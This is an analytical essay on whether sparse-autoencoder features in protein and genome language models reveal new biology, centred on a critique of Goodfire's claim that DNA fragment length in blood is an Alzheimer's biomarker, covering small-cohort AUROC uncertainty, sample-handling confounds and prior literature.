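The results also complicate the advice to trust features that reappear when an SAE is retrained. The HRD feature and all the zinc features fell below the team's threshold for reappearing, while many simple detectors of one amino acid passed it. Filtering by recurrence would have removed some of the features whose labels had the best biological support.

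### When nothing in the database matches

Database matching, like a probe, favours concepts people already have, and the search used for Evo 2 starts from a known concept. A feature that represents something unknown gets no match, and neither does a feature that represents nothing in particular. Kendiukhov tried to separate the two by checking whether unannotated Geneformer features fire alongside annotated ones. At least 95% of them do, but the features form only 6 to 12 large groups per layer, so almost any feature would fire alongside an annotated one. Kendiukhov accepts that a feature can pass this test and be "not noise" without being "biologically meaningful".

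The databases also cover some areas much better than others. Phage databases, for example, mostly describe phages that infect common human pathogens. Two databases are also not always independent. Bulloni and colleagues describe a feedback loop in records of disease-causing mutations, where earlier computer predictions influence the classifications used to train and test later programs. Something similar could weaken the InterPro confirmations. InterPro identifies domains mainly by their resemblance to known sequences, and ESM-2 also learned from sequences, so their agreement shows that a protein looks like a Nudix enzyme without showing that it works as one.

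In *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself*, Lindsey examined about 600 phage proteins of unknown function with two larger ESM-2 models to see how often "unannotated" means "new". The study used the models' overall activations, not SAE features. About 90 of the proteins had activations far from those of every known protein and formed small clusters, as undiscovered families might.

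A search of the full sequence databases found near-identical matches for 94% of the 600 proteins, and only 32 had no known relative. Only seven of those 32 were among the 90 unusual proteins, compared with about five expected by chance. One protein was identical to FlhD, a well-studied *E. coli* regulator that was missing from the phage database because it comes from a bacterium. Lindsey's team then predicted the structures of the 32 and found no new folds. Six resembled known structures, and most of the others were too short or too loosely folded to judge.

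"Not new" here means only that the protein already had a database entry, not that people understand it. For 82% of the proteins with a match, the matching entry was labelled "uncharacterized" or "hypothetical". So about three-quarters of the proteins in the sample are in databases but have no known function. A model could still have learned something about them that people haven't, but a database can't confirm it.

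### What a laboratory test adds

An experiment can test what a protein does even when there is no annotation to compare it with. Phages make proteins that block CRISPR, a bacterial defence, and *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* tested candidates for such proteins generated by a genome model. One had only a weak resemblance to known proteins, and the closest was a bacterial protein that helps switch on genes, so a database search would have suggested the wrong function. In the laboratory, the generated protein blocked CRISPR about as well as a natural inhibitor (0.89 compared with 0.87 on a scale where 1 is full protection). Two of the other successful designs had no significant match to any known sequence. But these experiments tested the model's output, so they do not show whether anyone has labelled its internal features correctly.

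A similar experiment could test InterPLM's proposals. Researchers could produce B2GFH1 and measure whether it breaks down the molecules that Nudix enzymes normally act on, then change the residue that activates feature 939 and measure again. For the proposed sugar-binding sites, they could change the residues at each site and see whether binding weakens. A fair test would include sites the feature did not pick out and proteins for which BLAST gives no answer.

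Such tests take more work than a database search, and the studies of features described here mostly don't include them. Simon and Zou present their binding sites as proposals, and Jedryszek and Crook mention laboratory experiments as a possible next step. Adams (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, likewise treats protein features that help with prediction but have no known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. In August 2025, a researcher quoted by MIT News described learning new biology from inside these models as something for "when the models get a lot more powerful". By late 2026, Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page claimed one such finding, that the length of DNA fragments in blood is a sign of Alzheimer's disease. The page cites a check in a second group of patients, not a laboratory experiment.

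## DNA fragment length as a sign of Alzheimer's disease

The Alzheimer's claim comes from Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, which Wang, Fang and colleagues published in January 2026. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a disease. Goodfire worked with Prima Mente, the company that built the model, and both have a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire sells interpretability services and advertises the project to potential customers in *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*. Prima Mente is developing blood tests for brain diseases, and a clinical study at 15 UK sites is already using its model, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN.

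### From a blood sample to nine features

When a cell dies, enzymes cut up its DNA, and some of the fragments end up in the blood. Most of a cell's DNA is wound around spools of protein, which protect it from these enzymes. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 base pairs (the paired letters of DNA) fit around a spool, and that another protein protects about 20 more. The most common fragment length in blood is therefore about 167 base pairs.

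DNA also carries methyl groups, small chemical tags that affect which genes are active. Their pattern, called methylation, differs between cell types, so it can help identify whether a fragment came from a neuron or a white blood cell.

Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token stands for a letter of DNA or a methyl group. Prima Mente then trained a second network to detect Alzheimer's from Pleiades' activations for blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. The second network combines the DNA fragments from each region of the genome, then combines the regions into one prediction per person. It uses only regions where methylation differs between cell types relevant to Alzheimer's.

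To find out which properties of the fragments these predictions depend on, Wang's team first used probes on Pleiades' last layer. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. The team then trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Nine features accounted for most of the network's success, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

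### From nine features to 11 measurements

If length is informative, a much simpler program should be able to detect Alzheimer's from length alone. The team calculated seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of fragments too short to go around a spool, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidates. They resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 candidates that their selection method picked in at least 90 of the samples. A simple formula then combined these 11 into a score for each person.

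The team replaced each measurement with its rank among the same person's regions, so the formula doesn't use a person's overall fragment length. If the average lengths in three regions were 160, 165 and 170 base pairs, making every fragment five base pairs longer would raise the averages to 165, 170 and 175 without changing the ranks. The formula can therefore only detect that fragments in some regions are unusually short or long compared with those in the same person's other regions.

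With 2,478 candidate measurements and only 81 people, some measurements would look useful by chance. Even if none had anything to do with Alzheimer's, about 124 would pass a test at the usual 5% significance level. Resampling removes only some of these, because a measurement that happens to separate the 81 people will often do so in resamples drawn from them. The important test is therefore on new people. The team used 25 from another cohort, OPTIMA, who differed from the first group in age and in how doctors had diagnosed them. For comparison, the team applied the same selection to measures of methylation and to estimates of which cells the DNA came from.

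| Measurements used | AUROC for the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

### What 0.78 means with 25 people

Suppose 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's and 13 did not. There are 12 × 13 = 156 ways to pair a patient with a healthy person. An AUROC of 0.78 means the patient had the higher score in about 122 of these pairs. With methylation, the patient had the higher score in about 86 pairs, and guessing would average 78.

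A few patients could account for a difference of 36 pairs, because each patient appears in 13 of them. If one patient who scored above all the healthy people had instead scored below them all, the AUROC would have dropped from 0.78 to 0.70. The interval is so wide because a single patient can change the result this much. The whole interval is above 0.5, so length is probably better than guessing, but the true AUROC could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent.

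Goodfire concludes that length generalises better than the other two measures, but the intervals are too wide to confirm this. A true AUROC of 0.7, for example, would be consistent with all three. The overlap doesn't prove that the measures are equally good either. The best evidence would be an interval for the difference between them, which the team doesn't report. Length's advantage over methylation is 0.23, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.55 if we treat the errors in the two results as independent. The real interval may be narrower because both scores come from the same people.

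The claim that methylation and cell type add information beyond fragment length is even weaker. Going from 0.78 to 0.84 means ranking nine more pairs correctly, and a change in one patient's score could affect more pairs than that. The 0.84 is also the best of six results on the same 25 people, so it is probably a little too high. The team would need about 330 people, half of them patients, to estimate an AUROC of 0.78 to within 0.05 either way.

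Wang and colleagues also tried the final formula on people with and without Parkinson's disease, and it did no better than chance (0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62). They take this as a sign that the formula may detect Alzheimer's in particular and not brain disease in general. But a formula that doesn't work well on new groups of people would also score about 0.5. It would be more informative to mix patients with the two diseases, process their blood together and see whether the formula can tell them apart.

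*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) reported that Pleiades itself detects both diseases with high accuracy. Pleiades probably does not rely on these 11 measurements to detect Parkinson's.

### A name the researchers did not expect

If researchers project their expectations onto a model, their labels should mostly name what they expected to find. Wang's team expected methylation to be the main signal, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's and the regions were an obvious place to look for it, but they reported fragment length instead. A label that contradicts the researchers' expectations is unlikely to be a projection, so their surprise is evidence for the label.

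The strength of this evidence depends on how surprised the team really was. The study doesn't cite a prediction written down in advance, and an unexpected discovery is good publicity for a company that sells a way to make discoveries. Fragment length was also one of the few properties the team had already probed for, so it was an obvious candidate once methylation didn't fit. Even if the team was surprised, chance or a flaw in the data can easily produce an unexpected result.

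"Fragment length" is much easier to check than "truth" or "stability", because a program can count the base pairs. The team also plotted Pleiades' activations and found that fragments of increasing length lie along a smooth U-shaped curve. They report that the curve has a distinctive shape near 167 base pairs, but they write in one place that it bends least there and in another that it bends most.

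The feature might instead track the number of tokens or methylation, and both alternatives still have to be ruled out. If each methyl group has its own token, as the description of Pleiades suggests, a fragment of 167 base pairs with five methyl groups has 172 tokens. A feature that tracks token count would therefore correlate strongly with length but also respond slightly to methylation. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than those with a lot, so a feature could correlate with length partly because it responds to methylation.

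Researchers can test both easily by editing the input. They could shorten a fragment without changing the methylation of what remains, or remove the methyl groups without changing its length, and see which edit affects the nine features. I expect "length" to prove correct, because the correlations are strong and a typical fragment has far more letters than methyl groups.

### Does Pleiades rely on length?

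The evidence that the predictions depend on these nine features comes from gradients, which usually predicted the direction of an effect correctly in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. A more direct test would be to remove the nine features, then nine others that are equally active, and compare how much each removal worsens the predictions. Goodfire says on its page for customers that the team removed the main signals to look for weaker ones, but it gives no results there.

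The simple formula's success doesn't show that Pleiades makes the same calculation. The nine features are correlated with the length of individual fragments, whereas the formula uses only the ranking of regions within a person. The second network might calculate something like that ranking, since it also combines fragments by region, but the formula could equally be a good idea that came from studying Pleiades and that Pleiades doesn't use. Checking whether the formula and the network make mistakes about the same people could help show which is right.

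### The disease or the handling of blood?

A feature can be correctly named and matter to the prediction without reflecting Alzheimer's. Fragment length could differ between patients and healthy people because of the disease or because of something that happened to their blood. Wang and colleagues state that their study can't distinguish between these explanations.

How a blood sample is handled can change the length of its DNA fragments. After the sample is taken, white blood cells in the tube begin to break open and release long pieces of DNA. The review *Emerging frontiers of cell-free DNA fragmentomics* cites a study in which this DNA contaminated samples left for more than six hours in a common type of tube. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* reports that, among 219 clinical samples, fragments were shorter in those processed immediately than in archived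 ones. Fragment size also varied significantly between the seven DNA extraction kits it compared.

Even a meal can affect the length of DNA fragments in the blood. Liu and colleagues describe a study in which the share of short fragments in healthy people's blood rose half an hour after eating, then fell below normal after two hours. If patients came to a clinic after lunch and healthy volunteers came before breakfast, their fragments might differ for reasons unrelated to the brain.

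Processing blood promptly or using preserving tubes seems to prevent some of these problems. The researchers who compared the kits also took blood from 23 healthy volunteers. They found no significant difference in fragment size between ordinary tubes processed within an hour and preserving tubes processed after one or three days. *Combining variant detection and fragment length analysis improves detection*, a study of lung cancer, likewise found that the type of tube made no significant difference to a score based on fragment length. But the ordinary tubes in that study were all processed within four hours, before contamination would be expected to become a problem.

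The most relevant warning comes from *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (Macías, Alba-Linares and colleagues, 2025), which compared blood from 35 Alzheimer's patients and 35 healthy people. The researchers traced the largest source of variation in their methylation data to long DNA that didn't belong in the samples. It made up about 55% of the DNA from patients and 42% of the DNA from healthy people. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it could easily mislead a program looking for signs of Alzheimer's. The contamination was also correlated with methylation levels, so it can distort measurements of methylation as well as fragment length.

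Handling is a less likely explanation for Goodfire's result for two reasons. The ranking removes any change that affects all regions equally, and the formula worked to some extent in a second cohort, whose samples would have had a different history. Neither reason is conclusive. Contamination might affect some regions more than others, because the same amount of stray DNA has a larger effect in regions that had less DNA to begin with. In the earlier example, if contamination added 11 base pairs to the average in the first region and two in the others, the averages would be 171, 167 and 172, and the first region would no longer have the shortest fragments. Patients in both cohorts might also differ from healthy people in similar ways, such as when they last ate or which drugs they take.

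To test whether handling affects the score, researchers could split blood samples in two and process one half immediately and the other a day later. If the score changed by as much as the typical difference between patients and healthy people, handling would be a serious alternative explanation for that difference.

The team also points out that some of the informative regions lie near genes linked to Alzheimer's. This would be more convincing if they had compared those regions with the others. Prima Mente chose all 354 regions for their relevance to cell types involved in the disease, so many of the others may be near such genes too.

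### A known measure with a new use

Fragment length was not a new concept. Researchers have measured it for years, and many have used it to look for disease:

- **Cancer:** DNA from tumours tends to be shorter than other DNA in the blood, but this doesn't always show up in the sample as a whole. *Multimodal analysis of genome-wide methylation, copy number aberrations, and end motif signatures* found more short fragments in people with liver cancer, but median lengths of 167.5 base pairs in early breast cancer and 168 in healthy people.
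- **Stroke:** Cui, Du and colleagues (2020), in *The Length and Distribution of Plasma Cell-Free DNA Fragments in Stroke Patients*, compared 48 patients with 20 healthy people. The patients had more fragments of 300 to 400 base pairs and fewer of 75 to 250.
- **ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement:** Heuer, Hsu and colleagues, in *Cell-free DNA fragmentation signatures for disease state prediction in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, an undated poster, analysed 192 samples from two cohorts. Fragments were shorter on average in patients in both, although only just significantly so in the second (p = 0.047).

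Fragment length is a known concept, and Goodfire doesn't claim to have discovered it. The novelty would be in using it to detect Alzheimer's. This weaker kind of novelty can be just as valuable to patients as a new concept. It is also much easier to check, because we only have to find out whether anyone had tried it before, rather than decide whether the idea resembles a familiar one, as with AlphaZero's chess plans.

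Liu's review describes an exploratory study, apparently a conference abstract from 2020, that compared the DNA fragments of Alzheimer's patients with those of healthy older people. The total amount of DNA was similar, but patients had significantly less of it at the usual peak of about 166 base pairs and at another of about 500. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' statement that the existing literature tied Alzheimer's to methylation "but not fragment length". A single abstract is still consistent with the more careful claim Goodfire makes elsewhere, that nobody had applied fragment analysis to Alzheimer's systematically.

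The 2020 result may not be reliable. Five years later, Macías's team, which seems to include several of the same researchers, found no significant difference in typical fragment size. The median was 167 base pairs in patients and 165 in healthy people (p = 0.451). This doesn't refute Goodfire's result, because the formula ignores overall length, but it does make "Alzheimer's patients have shorter fragments" a poor summary of what Goodfire found. Goodfire's more specific finding, that fragments in certain regions are unusually short or long compared with those in the rest of the same person's sample, may be new.

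How much Pleiades contributed is also open to question, since every ingredient was already known. Anyone who knew the cancer research could have calculated the same 2,478 measurements without a 7-billion-weight model. Goodfire describes the contribution as "hypothesis triage", or help deciding which of many possible signals to investigate first. That seems fair, as nobody appears to have tested these particular measurements before Pleiades drew attention to length.

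### Larger cohorts

The dataset page *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease* describes a much larger collection of samples, with DNA fragments from 1,446 people. It states that an analysis of the fragments detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 people, but it gives no date or measure of accuracy.

The data seem to overlap with those of Annapragada and colleagues (2026), in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, since both describe a validation group of 231 people and a discovery group of 570 or 571. Annapragada and colleagues studied 1,576 people and built a test for liver disease. Their abstract reports changes in the fragments of people with various other conditions, but no test for Alzheimer's. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Based Liquid Biopsy May Detect Liver Fibrosis, Cirrhosis and Chronic Disease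 Signals* (2026) explains that the study found signals associated with neurodegenerative disease but had too few cases to develop a separate test for each condition. (Several of these researchers also have a commercial interest, as founders of companies that work on such tests.)

These results make it more plausible that brain diseases affect DNA fragments in the blood, but they don't confirm Goodfire's 11 measurements. The samples might not be suitable for testing them. Prima Mente had about 370 million fragments per person, whereas Johns Hopkins Medicine reports about 40 million per analysis. With so few, it would be hard to measure length accurately in one small region.

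Goodfire says validation in larger cohorts is under way and promises a further publication on its page for customers. To make the validation convincing, the team should fix the 11 measurements and their weights beforehand, and process blood from patients and healthy people the same way.
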